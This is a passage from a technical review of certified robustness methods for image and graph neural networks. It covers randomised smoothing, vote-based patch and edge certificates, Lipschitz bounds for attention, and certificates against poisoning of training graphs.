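| Input values | 3,072 | 150,528 |
| Tokens | 16 | 196 |
| Layers | 3 | 12 |
| Heads per layer | 3 | 12 |
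| Attention scores in the whole model | 2,304 | about 5.5 million |

Each attention score in ViT-Base is a sum of 64 products, so computing all the scores takes about 354 million products of uncertain numbers, before the softmax weights multiply the values. ViT-Base also uses layer normalisation and GELU, which the contest models do not use.

Loose bounds are a greater obstacle than the number of parameters. In the 2024 contest, α,β-CROWN verified all 18 instances for VGG-16, a convolutional ReLU network with 138 million parameters, although some of those instances allowed only a few pixels to change. Loose bounds in one layer widen the input ranges of the next, and after twelve layers of attention and normalisation, the bounds may be too loose for any feasible number of splits to repair. A faster processor can examine more cases, but it doesn't tighten the initial bounds.

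## What can be guaranteed for networks too large to analyse layer by layer?

Three families of methods can give guarantees for large networks without bounding every hidden value. Randomised smoothing runs the network on many noisy copies of the input and takes a vote. The second family also takes a vote, but each vote uses a different fragment of the input, so a local attack can affect only some of the votes. The third uses Lipschitz bounds, which limit how fast a network's output can change as its input changes.

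| Method | What the guarantee covers | Is it certain? |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised smoothing | The vote over noisy copies | No, it holds with high probability |
| Voting over partial inputs | The vote over fragments | Yes |
| Lipschitz bounds | The network itself, usually after a redesign | Yes, if the computed bound is correct |

The two voting methods work with a network of any size or type because they only need to run it, but they guarantee nothing about a single run of that network on the original input.

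### Votes over noisy images

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value and let the network classify the result. The smoothed classifier outputs the class that is most likely under this noise. If the winner has probability p_A and the runner-up p_B, the output can't change for any image within the Euclidean distance

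R = (σ/2) · ( Ψ⁻¹(p_A) − Ψ⁻¹(p_B) ),

where Ψ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the radius is 0.64, for pixel values scaled from 0 to 1.

The formula holds for any network because moving the image by a distance r moves its cloud of noisy copies by only r, and the old and new clouds overlap. In *Lipschitz Thinking*, a review of certified networks, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) express this as a limit on the rate of change, with Ψ⁻¹ of a class's probability changing by at most r/σ. In the example, an attack of size 0.3 can lower the winning class's probability from 0.9 to 0.75 at worst, and one of size 0.64 to 0.5.

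Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a large network, so the certifier estimates it from samples. Suppose the network assigns the same class to all 1,000 noisy copies of an image, and the certifier accepts a 0.1 per cent risk of error. It can guarantee only that p_A is at least 0.9931, which gives a radius of 1.23 for σ = 0.5. With 100,000 copies, the radius rises to 1.91, an increase of about 55 per cent for a hundred times as much computation. The risk applies to each image separately, so a test set of 10,000 images could contain around ten false certificates.

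Smoothing has produced certificates for far larger transformers than any layer-by-layer verifier. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) removed most of the noise added for smoothing with an image-generation model, then applied a large pretrained classifier. They reached a certified accuracy of 71 per cent at a Euclidean radius of 0.5 on ImageNet, a dataset of photographs in 1,000 classes.

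A guarantee for a Euclidean ball also covers any pixel box that fits inside it. The box with ε = 1/255 around a CIFAR-10 image fits inside a ball of radius 0.22, so the radius of 0.64 in the example would cover it. For an image with 150,528 values, the ball would need a radius of 1.52, so smoothing becomes less suitable for pixel boxes as images get larger.

### Noise on edges

A graph needs a different kind of noise because an edge either exists or doesn't. Flipping every pair of nodes with the same probability is the simplest choice, but it would ruin a sparse graph by adding too many false edges. In Cora, a flip probability of 1 per cent would delete about 54 of the 5,429 citations and add more than 73,000 false ones. *Efficient Robustness Certificates for Discrete Data* (Bojchevski, Gasteiger and Günnemann, 2020) therefore uses one probability for deleting an existing edge and a much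 smaller one for adding a missing edge.

The certificate is easy to derive if the noise only deletes edges. Let q be the deletion probability and p the share of noisy graphs on which the network predicts class c.

Suppose the attacker deletes k edges. On the original graph, the noise would remove all k of them with probability qᵏ, and the remaining noise is the same for both graphs. At worst, every wrong vote on the original graph occurs in just these cases, so on the attacked graph class c still gets at least

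1 − (1 − p)/qᵏ

of the votes. If the attacker instead adds k edges, the noise removes all of them with probability qᵏ, which leaves an ordinary noisy copy of the original graph. Class c then gets at least p·qᵏ of the votes.

The prediction holds if the class keeps more than half of the vote. With p = 0.99 and q = 0.8, this certifies the prediction against up to 17 edge deletions but only 3 additions. When the vote is nearly unanimous, noise that also adds a few edges can strengthen the guarantee against additions. For the general case, Bojchevski, Gasteiger and Günnemann group the noisy graphs by how much more likely the attack makes them. The number of groups depends on the number of changed edges, not the size of the graph, so the calculation stays fast for large graphs.

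When the deletion probability is high, the guarantee may be strong mainly because the vote makes little use of the graph. With q = 0.8, a node with two incoming edges loses both in 64 per cent of the noisy graphs, so its class often depends on its own features alone.

This certificate treats the network as a black box, so it can't use the fact that a distant node has less influence. *Randomized Message-Interception Smoothing* (Scholten, Schuchardt and colleagues, 2022) uses this fact to certify robustness against an attacker who controls all the features of a few nodes. Its noise randomly deletes edges and hides the features of randomly chosen nodes, so it may intercept the attacker's messages before they reach the target.

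Suppose the noise deletes each edge and hides each node with probability 0.5, and one path of two edges leads from the attacker's node to the target. The attacker's message arrives only if both edges survive and the attacker's node stays visible, which happens with probability 0.5³ = 0.125. Otherwise, the attack does not change the target's prediction. The attack can therefore change at most 12.5 per cent of the votes, so a class with more than 62.5 per cent of the votes is safe, however much the attacker changes the features. If the attacker controls two such nodes on separate paths, the probabilities add up to at most 0.25, and the class needs more than 75 per cent.

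The certifier can bound the probability of interception from the graph, but it must estimate the vote shares from samples. The guarantees that both graph methods give about the vote therefore hold only with high probability.

### Votes over image bands

A defence against adversarial patches that works by voting doesn't need random noise. In *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks*, Levine and Feizi (2020) give the network one narrow band of columns at a time and blank out the rest of the image.

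Take an image 32 pixels wide and bands 4 pixels wide. A band can start at any column, wrapping around at the right edge, so the network casts 32 votes. Let the adversarial patch be 5 pixels wide and start at column s. A band overlaps it if the band starts anywhere from column s − 3 to column s + 4, which makes

5 + 4 − 1 = 8

bands. The other 24 votes can't change, because those bands contain no altered pixel. Each of the 8 affected votes can at most move from the leading class to its closest rival, which reduces the lead by 2. The total loss is at most 16, so a lead above 16 is safe.

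If the vote is 25 to 7, for example, the worst attack makes it 17 to 15, but a vote of 24 to 8 could end in a tie. The certificate holds with certainty because the classifier evaluates every band, and it covers patches of any height. It cannot certify any image against two separate patches of this size, because they could affect 16 votes and the lead would have to exceed 32, the total number of votes.

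Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers*, replaced the convolutional networks in this scheme with vision transformers. Unlike a convolutional network, which has to process the blank area as part of the picture, a vision transformer can drop every token whose image patch is fully hidden. This is possible because self-attention accepts any number of tokens and the position vectors record where the remaining ones belong.

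This also saves computation. ViT-Base cuts an image of 224 by 224 pixels into 14 columns of 14 tokens. A band 19 pixels wide usually touches two of these columns, so 28 of the 196 tokens remain. Each attention head then computes 784 scores instead of 38,416.

Salman, Jain and colleagues certified about 38 per cent of ImageNet test images against a square patch covering 2 per cent of the pixels, a large advance at the time. But their classifier bases each vote on less than a tenth of the image, which puts it at a clear disadvantage.

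### Masks that cover the patch

PatchCleanser, a method that Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal published in 2022, hides a small part of the image instead of most of it. It uses a set of masks chosen so that at least one of them covers the adversarial patch completely, wherever the patch is. Classification takes two rounds:

1. Apply each mask separately. If all predictions agree, output that class.
2. Otherwise, take each mask that disagreed with the majority and combine it with every mask in the set. If all these predictions match the first prediction of that mask, output its class. If no mask passes this test, output the majority class.

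If the network classifies the clean image correctly under every pair of masks, no patch of the assumed size can change the output. Let M be a mask that covers the patch. Any pair that includes M hides the patch completely, so the network makes the same correct prediction as on the clean image under that pair. If all first-round predictions agree, they match the correct prediction under M. If they disagree, any mask with a wrong prediction fails the second round, because combining it with M gives the correct class. If M is in the minority, it passes the second round, and the output is correct. If M is in the majority, the output is the majority class, which is correct.

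Checking this condition for 36 masks takes 666 runs of the network, including both single masks and pairs. Ordinary classification takes only 36 runs if the first round is unanimous. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) lists an accuracy of 83.9 per cent on unchanged ImageNet images and a certified accuracy of 62.1 per cent for the same 2 per cent patch. This certified accuracy is about 24 percentage points higher than with the bands. The guarantee is again certain, and applies to the whole masking procedure, including the network.

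Later work has developed both approaches. *CertMask* (2025) looks for masks with optimal coverage. *MRCert* (2026) treats PatchCURE as the state of the art for masking and CrossCert as the state of the art for voting, and notes that many of the leading certified defences use vision transformers.

*MRCert* addresses how to certify images that already contain a patch. In the band scheme, a lead above 16 on a received image also proves that the clean original would get the same class, since the two images differ by only one patch. But the lead may be too small to prove this even when the defence succeeds. For example, an attack might reduce a vote from 26–6 to 18–14. The prediction is still correct, but the user gets no certificate because they see only the attacked image.

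### Votes over groups of edges

*GNNCert* (Xia, Yang and colleagues, 2024) applies the same reasoning to graph classification. A hash function, a fixed rule that turns its input into a seemingly random number, assigns each pair of nodes to one of T groups. The method then builds T graphs, each with all the nodes but only one group's edges, and takes a vote among a graph network's predictions for them.

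Adding or deleting an edge changes only the graph for that edge's group, so each change affects at most one vote and reduces the lead by at most 2. A lead above 2k is therefore safe against k changes. With 30 groups and a vote of 24 to 6, the lead is 18 and the classifier is safe against any 8 edge changes. An edge's group must depend only on the two nodes it connects. If groups were assigned by an edge's position in a list, deleting the first edge could move all the others to different groups.

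Unlike randomised smoothing, the method needs no sampling and gives a certain answer, and unlike the exact verifiers for graph networks, it doesn't slow down with deeper networks or larger budgets. The difficulty is that each vote uses very little of the graph. A molecule with 20 bonds leaves an average of two bonds in each of ten groups, which is hardly enough to recognise a ring. If the hash uses the node numbers, the vote can also change when someone renumbers the nodes, even though the graph network itself ignores their order. (Splitting a training graph into groups can protect against tampering with the training data, which is a separate problem.)

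### From a Lipschitz constant to a certificate

A function has the Lipschitz constant L if its output never moves more than L times as far as its input. For a classifier with this constant in Euclidean distance, a change of size ε to the image moves the vector of class scores by at most Lε. The difference between two scores then changes by at most √2·Lε, with the worst case when one falls and the other rises by the same amount. The prediction is therefore safe for every change smaller than

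margin / (√2·L).

Computing the margin takes only one run of the network, so this certificate needs the least computation of all. For L = 1 and a radius of 36/255, a common choice in this literature, the margin has to exceed 0.2. That radius is small. A change spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image can alter each one by about 0.65 of a brightness step, which is less than the verification contest's box allows. But a single value can change by 36 steps if the others stay the same.

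It is hard to find a Lipschitz constant L small enough to be useful. Multiplying the layers' constants always gives a valid bound, but twelve layers with a constant of 2 give a bound of 4,096. Researchers therefore train networks whose layers each have a constant close to 1. For a linear layer, the constant is the largest singular value of the weight matrix, which is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector.

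### Why dot-product attention has no global constant

Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2021), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, proved that no finite constant exists for standard attention. A small example shows why. Take three tokens that are single numbers, x, t and −t, and let queries, keys and values all equal the tokens. The first token's scores are x², xt and −xt. For x = 0, all scores are 0, the weights are 1/3 each, and the output is 0. For a small x, the output is approximately

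x · (1 + 2t²)/3.

The output moves about 67 times as far as x when t = 10, and about 6,667 times as far when t = 100. No single number bounds this ratio for all t. When tokens are large, a tiny change in the query causes a large change in the scores, and the shifted weights then multiply large values.

Softmax isn't to blame. Nair (2025), in *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz*, proved that its constant is 1/2, whether one measures distance by the largest change, the total change or the Euclidean length. If the score of token i rises, its weight w_i rises at the rate w_i(1 − w_i). If the score of another token j rises, w_i falls at the rate w_i·w_j. The absolute values of these rates add up to

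2w_i(1 − w_i),

which is largest at w_i = 1/2, where it equals 1/2. This proves the claim for the largest change. Since the table of rates is symmetric, the same holds for the total change, and a standard inequality extends the result to the Euclidean length. The bound can't be improved, because two tokens that share nearly all the weight equally come arbitrarily close to it. Many earlier papers used a constant of 1. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, prove the value of 1/2 as well.

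Pixel values are bounded, so a vision transformer's tokens are bounded too. *How Smooth Is Attention?* (Castin, Ablin and Peyré) shows that, for bounded tokens, the Lipschitz constant of self-attention grows no faster than the square root of the number of tokens. The bound also includes a factor that depends on how large the tokens can be, and this factor may still be too large for a useful certificate.

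Havens, Araujo and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-grained Local Sensitivity Analysis of Standard Dot-Product Self-Attention*, avoid a global constant by bounding how far the output can move from its value at one particular image. Let X hold the original tokens and X′ the altered ones, let P be the matrix of attention weights, and let W combine the value and output matrices. For one head, the change in the output is

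P(X)(X′ − X)W + (P(X′) − P(X))X′W.

The first term is linear in the change to the tokens, so a singular value gives its maximum size exactly. The second term describes the change in the weights and needs a looser bound, which grows with the size of the tokens. The resulting bound on the change in the output becomes the perturbation size for the next layer, and this repeats through to the class scores.

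This gave useful certificates that hold with certainty for vision transformers with ordinary dot-product attention, on CIFAR-10 and on photographs of house numbers. The layers around the attention had Lipschitz constants of at most 1. Havens and colleagues bounded the Lipschitz constant of softmax by 1, so Nair's result would halve their bound on the second term. The total bound would shrink by less than half, because they found that the first term dominates.

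### Redesigned attention

Most researchers have changed the attention formula instead. Kim and colleagues replaced the dot product by a negative squared distance,

s_ij = −‖q_i − k_j‖²,

and used the same matrix for queries and keys. In the three-token example, the tokens t and −t then get weights close to zero when t is large, because they are far from x. Their values can no longer dominate the output. This version, called L2 attention, has a finite constant, but Brau and colleagues note that the known bound gets worse as the number of tokens grows.

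LipsFormer, a transformer from 2023, scales queries and keys to a fixed length, which limits every attention score. It also drops the division in layer normalisation, which helps linear bound propagation too. Nair's improved bound on the Lipschitz constant of this kind of attention still contains the square of the number of tokens, which is 38,416 for the 196 tokens of ViT-Base. The true constant may be far smaller, but a certificate has to use the bound.

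Furuya, Murari and Schönlieb (2026), in *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers*, treat attention as one step of gradient descent. If the step is short enough and the other tokens stay fixed, a change to one token changes its output by at most the same amount. They also prove that such transformers can approximate any function with the corresponding limits. However, an image attack can change all tokens at once. The Lipschitz constant for changes in the other tokens is finite but can exceed 1, and it depends on the depth of the network and the range of the tokens.

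### CertViT and LipShiFT

*CertViT* (Gupta and Verma, 2023) starts from trained vision transformers and replaces their attention with L2 attention. It then alternates between shrinking each layer's weights towards zero to lower the Lipschitz constant and adjusting them to keep the layer's outputs on training images close to the original ones. For a six-layer CIFAR-10 model, the bound fell from 8.2 × 10¹⁶ to 9.1.

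Menon, Franco and Günnemann (2025), in *LipShiFT*, removed attention. Their model mixes information between tokens by shifting some of each token's entries to neighbouring positions, which can't increase the distance between two inputs. They call it a vision transformer, but its results don't show that attention can be certified.

The table gives certified accuracies, in per cent, at a radius of 36/255. The last column gives results for the best convolutional residual network that Menon and colleagues list for comparison.

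| Dataset | CertViT | LipShiFT | Residual network |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 33.1 | 65.2 | 78.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | 9.1 | 35.8 | 50.1 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 2.3 | 28.1 | 37.0 |

LipShiFT used extra generated images for the first two datasets. Menon and colleagues write that it beats CertViT on Tiny ImageNet with a model nearly half the size, but the sizes they list for CertViT's models are ten times those Gupta and Verma report. By Gupta and Verma's figures, CertViT's model has 9.1 million parameters, while LipShiFT's has 49 million.

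Gupta and Verma claim better certified accuracy than earlier Lipschitz-trained networks, based on convolutional networks to which they applied the same method. One of these reached 69.1 per cent on CIFAR-10, compared with 67.6 for the best earlier method, but their result on Tiny ImageNet was slightly lower than the best earlier one. Their transformer reached 33.1 per cent on CIFAR-10, less than half the convolutional network's figure.

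Of 14 transformers pretrained on ImageNet, only the two smallest got any certificates, with certified accuracies of 21.7 and 17.3 per cent. For ViT-Base with 16-pixel patches, the bound was still about 1,720, so a certificate would need a margin above 343. The 21.7 per cent is hard to reconcile with the 2.3 per cent on Tiny ImageNet, which has a fifth as many classes and where the model's bound was similar.

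In their October 2026 review, Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional models. Strictly, this overlooks CertViT, which used the same radius of 36/255 as the convolutional networks. But the certified accuracies at that radius support the review's view that Lipschitz transformers are more useful for stable training than for certification.

Size alone does not prevent certification. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) builds networks with up to two billion parameters from shifts and orthogonal matrices, which preserve distances exactly. It leaves out attention because attention's Lipschitz constant is hard to control. The largest networks were certified on 41.2 per cent of ImageNet images at radius 36/255 and, after separate training, on 22.4 per cent at radius 1. A network with 512 million parameters was certified on 81.7 per cent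 of CIFAR-10 images at radius 36/255. In tests on 400 ImageNet classes, widening the network kept improving its certified accuracy.

### When the computed constant is too low

A Lipschitz certificate is guaranteed to hold only if L is a true upper bound. Many programs estimate the largest singular value of a matrix with the power method, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by the matrix and approaches the true value from below. If the program stops early and underestimates the constant of each of twelve layers by 5 per cent, the certified radius is 85 per cent too large. CertViT and LipShiFT use the power method. Brau and colleagues recommend Gram iteration, which approaches the true value from above.

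LipShiFT's certificates also rely on an unjustified adjustment for dropout, which randomly sets some of the network's hidden numbers to zero during training. When computing certificates, Menon and colleagues multiply the Lipschitz constant by 1 minus the dropout rate. But in PyTorch, the software they used, dropout does nothing after training, so it can't make the finished network less sensitive. At a dropout rate of 0.6, the highest they tried, the adjustment makes every certified radius 2.5 times as large. In their tests, this rate gave the lowest ordinary accuracy and the highest certified accuracy, and they attribute the high certified accuracy to the scaling.

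On CIFAR-10 without extra images, LipShiFT kept 65.0 per cent accuracy under strong attacks, just above its certified 63.2 per cent. This result is consistent with the overall certified figure but doesn't prove that the individual certificates are correct.

Brau and colleagues report that Tobler, Syeda and Murray found exploitable flaws in the reference program of GloRo, a well-known Lipschitz method. In one demonstration, the program certified 98.42 per cent of a handwritten-digit test set, even though attacks within the certified radius succeeded on most of the images. Tobler and colleagues wrote a replacement certifier and proved its code correct with a program-verification tool.

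## Can a guarantee cover tampering with the graph used for training?

So far, the attacker could act only after training, when the weights were fixed. This is often realistic for an image classifier, because the photograph to classify plays no part in training. In node classification, the same graph is often used for both training and prediction. A bank may know the status of a few hundred accounts, train a network on the whole payment graph, and then use it to label the other accounts in that graph. A fraudster who adds one payment before training changes the messages that labelled accounts receive during training, which changes the learned weights. The same payment also changes the messages that reach the fraudster's account at prediction time.

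Tampering with training data is called poisoning. The attacker may change edges, node features or the labels of the training nodes. *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues, 2024) gives an example on the Karate Club, a small social network, where flipping one label reduces a graph convolutional network's accuracy by 50 per cent.

### Training inside the verification problem

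Let B contain every version of the training data within the attacker's budget, and let m_t be the margin at node t. The prediction at t is safe if m_t stays positive for every D′ in B after training on D′. Checking this means solving one optimisation problem inside another:

minimise m_t(θ, D′) over all D′ in B,  
where the weights θ minimise the training loss on D′

Ordinary verification treats the weights as constants, but here they depend on D′, so even a linear layer multiplies two unknowns. The weights also result from hundreds of training steps.

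### A kernel in place of training

Sabanayagam and colleagues avoid following the training steps by considering infinitely wide networks. The neural tangent kernel Q is a table with one number, Q_ij, for each pair of nodes. Q_ij measures how much a training step that changes the output at node i also changes the output at node j. It is the inner product of the two outputs' gradients with respect to the weights, averaged over random initial weights. In an infinitely wide network, the kernel stays constant during training, and training with a standard margin-based loss gives the same classifier as a support vector machine that uses Q as its kernel.

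With two classes, labelled +1 and −1, this machine predicts the sign of

p_t = Σ y_i α_i Q_ti,

where the sum runs over the labelled nodes. The influence α_i of node i lies between 0 and a constant C. It is 0 if y_i p_i > 1, so that the machine classifies node i correctly with room to spare. It is C if y_i p_i < 1, and may lie anywhere in between if y_i p_i = 1.

Suppose there are two labelled nodes, with C = 1, Q₁₁ = Q₂₂ = 1 and Q₁₂ = 0.6. The target node has Q_t1 = 0.8 and Q_t2 = 0.5.

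| Labels of nodes 1 and 2 | Influence of each | p_t |
|---|---|---|
| +1, +1 | 0.625 | 0.81 |
| +1, −1 | 1 | 0.3 |
| −1, +1 | 1 | −0.3 |

Flipping the label of node 1 changes the prediction, so it cannot be certified against one flip. Retraining after the flip also raises both influences from 0.625 to 1.

The features and edges affect this calculation only through Q, which stays fixed when the attacker changes only labels. The rules for α_i can therefore replace the inner optimisation problem. Each labelled node needs one binary variable for its label and two to select the case that applies. Each remaining product is a label times a continuous variable, so linear inequalities can describe it exactly, as they do for messages across uncertain edges. The result is a mixed-integer program with no approximation.

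The answer is exact only for infinitely wide networks. If the narrowest layer has width w, the network's output differs from the machine's by on the order of ln w/√w, with a probability that approaches 1 as w grows. Nobody has worked out the constants in this bound, so a user can't tell whether a particular network is wide enough, and the certificate for a real network is good evidence but not a proof.

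In *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026) encode the gradient steps of training in a mixed-integer program. This removes the need for a kernel, but the program also contains products of continuous variables, and they tested it only on small models.

### Label changes at one node and at many

Sabanayagam and colleagues ran one test on the two largest classes of the citation network Cora-ML, with 20 labelled nodes. They certified correct predictions against one flipped label for 79.1 per cent of nodes with a PageRank-based network, 52.8 per cent with GraphSAGE (a network with sum aggregation), and 22.7 per cent with an ordinary neural network that ignores the edges. They could not certify any node against four flips with any of the networks.

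Since one poisoned training set has to serve for all targets, a collective certificate is more realistic here. The table shows the share of 50 random nodes that keep their predicted class, right or wrong, under the worst single attack:

| Labels flipped, of 20 | Graph convolutional network | Network without edges |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.4% | 66.0% |
| 2 | 55.6% | 44.0% |
| 3 | 46.8% | 40.0% |
| 4 | 43.6% | 38.8% |
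| 5 | 43.6% | 37.6% |
| 6 | 41.6% | 34.4% |
| 10 | 8.4% | 17.2% |

Between three and six flips, the share hardly falls. Sabanayagam and colleagues found similar plateaus on other datasets and consider the cause unclear. One possibility is that a moderate attack pushes nearly every node into the same class. Nodes already in that class would keep their prediction, and changing them too would require attacking both classes at once.

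The ranking of architectures varied between datasets, but removing the ReLUs from a graph convolutional network usually made it at least as robust. With all six classes of Citeseer and 120 labelled nodes, a single flip reduced the standard network's certified accuracy from 66 to 10.7 per cent. Because the method is exact, this drop is due to the wide network's fragility, not loose bounds.

The program becomes much harder to solve as the number of labels grows, and the collective certificate on the two-class Cora-ML graph already took 4.2 hours on average. Trying every labelling would have been a useful comparison, although Sabanayagam and colleagues call this infeasible beyond one or two flips. Up to six flips among 20 labels allow only 60,460 labellings, and fitting a support vector machine to 20 points is quick.

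With a small enough C, every influence equals C whatever the labels are. The prediction is then the sign of Σ y_i Q_ti, and the best attack flips the labels that contribute most to the sum. If the contributions are 0.5, 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 and −0.2, the sum is 1.5. One flip lowers it to 0.5 and a second to −0.5, so the prediction is safe against one flip but not two. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) uses this shortcut to certify some CIFAR-10 images against up to 1,000 label flips, 2 per cent of the training set. It includes no graph experiments. Such a small C can also reduce ordinary accuracy.

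### Poisoned features and backdoors

An attacker who changes node features also changes the kernel, so the program multiplies unknown influences by unknown kernel entries, both of which are continuous. *Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (Gosch, Sabanayagam and colleagues, 2024) presents QPCert, a method that bounds each kernel entry separately and lets the products vary within those bounds. This ignores that all the entries come from the same features, so QPCert is sound but incomplete for the kernel machine. In the paper's tests, the certificates were close to what attacks could achieve for small feature changes and looser for large ones.

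QPCert also covers backdoors, in which the attacker alters both the training data and the features of the node to be classified. Even when the attacker could alter every labelled node, all the graph networks had a higher certified accuracy than the network without edges. When the attacker could alter only unlabelled nodes, the changes did not affect the training of the network without edges, which never uses those nodes. For small and moderate changes, nearly all the graph networks still had a certified accuracy above that network's accuracy.

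Neither kernel method lets the attacker change edges, so neither covers the fraudster's extra payment.

### Voting among separately trained networks

Voting over groups of edges can protect a graph classifier during training as well as at prediction time. *Deterministic Certification of Graph Neural Networks against Graph Poisoning Attacks* (Li, Pang and colleagues, 2025) presents PGNNCert, which trains a separate network on each group of edges. Changing an edge alters only one network, so, as in GNNCert, k edge changes cannot overturn a lead of more than 2k votes. The guarantee holds with certainty and doesn't require wide networks.

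A fraudster who opens an account and makes 100 payments could affect every group. PGNNCert's second version therefore splits each undirected edge into two directed ones and groups them by sender. All messages from the new account then fall into one group, so the account can alter only one vote. However, changing an ordinary edge may now alter two votes. With 60 networks on Cora-ML, this version certified 58.8 per cent of nodes against 25 changes.

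Li and colleagues also claim protection against changed features. Gosch, Chen and colleagues object in *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) that this doesn't hold for node classification, where every group contains all the nodes. Changing the features of one labelled node could therefore alter all the networks.

They also identify a more basic problem: common graph datasets are too sparse to divide. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so each of 1,000 groups still gets 50. Cora-ML has only 843 training labels in their setup. Splitting these into 80 groups leaves each network about ten labels for seven classes, and accuracy falls from 79 to around 40 per cent. Splitting Cora-ML's 7,981 edges into 800 groups leaves each group about ten edges among 2,810 nodes.

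The ST-GPA method fills in the missing data separately within each group. When the labels are split, it first spreads the known labels along the edges and adds the 50 highest-scoring guesses per class to the training set. It then trains a network and adds that network's most confident predictions in the same way. When the edges are split, it trains a network on the few remaining edges, adds edges between pairs of nodes that the network confidently assigns to the same class, and trains again.

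The vote still gives a valid certificate because each group's additions depend only on that group and on data assumed to be clean. The assignment to groups must not depend on anything the attacker can change, so ST-GPA computes it from the node features. The guarantee therefore assumes that nobody has tampered with the features.

On two-class Cora-ML, the label version performed about as well as the exact kernel method:

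| Labels flipped | ST-GPA | Kernel method |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 66.5% | 68.7% |
| 10% | 36.2% | 32.6% |

ST-GPA can exceed an exact method because the two methods certify different classifiers. It also handles far more labels, including those of a citation graph with 169,343 nodes. On the smaller datasets, protection against label and edge changes together is much weaker. About ten groups is the practical limit there, and hardly any node gets a certificate for even one change.

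The additions rely on neighbours usually belonging to the same class. On artificial graphs, ST-GPA began to help when about 60 per cent of edges joined nodes of the same class, and it worked well when more than 70 per cent did. In a payment network where fraudulent accounts mainly deal with honest ones, the method may not work.

Splitting the data doesn't always give the best certificate. On image data, Mohgaonkar and colleagues found that a single model trained on all the data could have much higher certified accuracy than a vote among models trained on parts of it.

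### The network that ignores the edges

A network that classifies each node from its own features alone never uses the edges, so no edge change can affect it, either during training or at prediction time. Its certified accuracy against edge changes equals its ordinary accuracy for any budget. A certificate for a graph network has to exceed that figure to offer any advantage in certified accuracy. Gosch, Chen and colleagues report these ordinary accuracies for networks trained without splitting the data:

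| Dataset | Network without edges | Graph convolutional network | PageRank-based network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML | 74.0% | 78.8% | 85.1% |
| Citeseer | 70.4% | 67.5% | 72.3% |
| Cora | 67.8% | 76.2% | 83.4% |
| PubMed | 73.1% | 83.7% | 87.5% |

Certified accuracy can't exceed ordinary accuracy, so on Citeseer, even a perfect certificate for this graph convolutional network would guarantee less accuracy than a model that ignores the edges. On Cora-ML, it would guarantee at most about five percentage points more than such a model.

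Gosch, Chen and colleagues ran PGNNCert with its published code and data splits, using 60 groups. It was less accurate than the network without edges on every dataset they tested, so they consider its certificates against edge changes vacuous. ST-GPA stayed above this baseline for small budgets with 60 groups and for larger budgets with 600. The size of PGNNCert's shortfall may depend on the setup. Li and colleagues report that it is 83 to 85 per cent accurate on PubMed, compared with 73.1 per cent in the table, but they used different data splits and networks.

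The baseline also shows why a large certified budget can be misleading. Using more groups lets a vote withstand more changes, but leaves each network with fewer edges. On Cora-ML, plain splitting fell below the baseline at about 30 groups. Randomised smoothing has a similar problem when the noise deletes most edges.

ST-GPA may need a stricter baseline. With 800 groups on Cora-ML, each network starts with about ten real edges, so the edges it adds must come almost entirely from the node features. The same procedure run with no real edges would be immune to every edge change. Gosch, Chen and colleagues report that ST-GPA still works well as the number of groups grows, which suggests that a version with no real edges might be nearly as accurate. Their comparison uses a plain network without the added edges, so it doesn't show how much the real graph contributes.

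The same test applies to certificates against edge changes at prediction time. Whether the certified network is worth using depends on how its certified accuracy compares with the baseline's. The number of nodes a verifier settles only measures the verifier's performance. Comparing averages can hide some of the benefit, because a graph network may have certificates for nodes that the baseline misclassifies.

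The argument doesn't extend to label poisoning, because a network without edges still learns from the poisoned labels and was often more fragile than networks with edges in the kernel experiments. The argument is also weaker where node features carry little information. For example, a classifier that ignores the bonds in a molecule can't distinguish between substances made of the same atoms.
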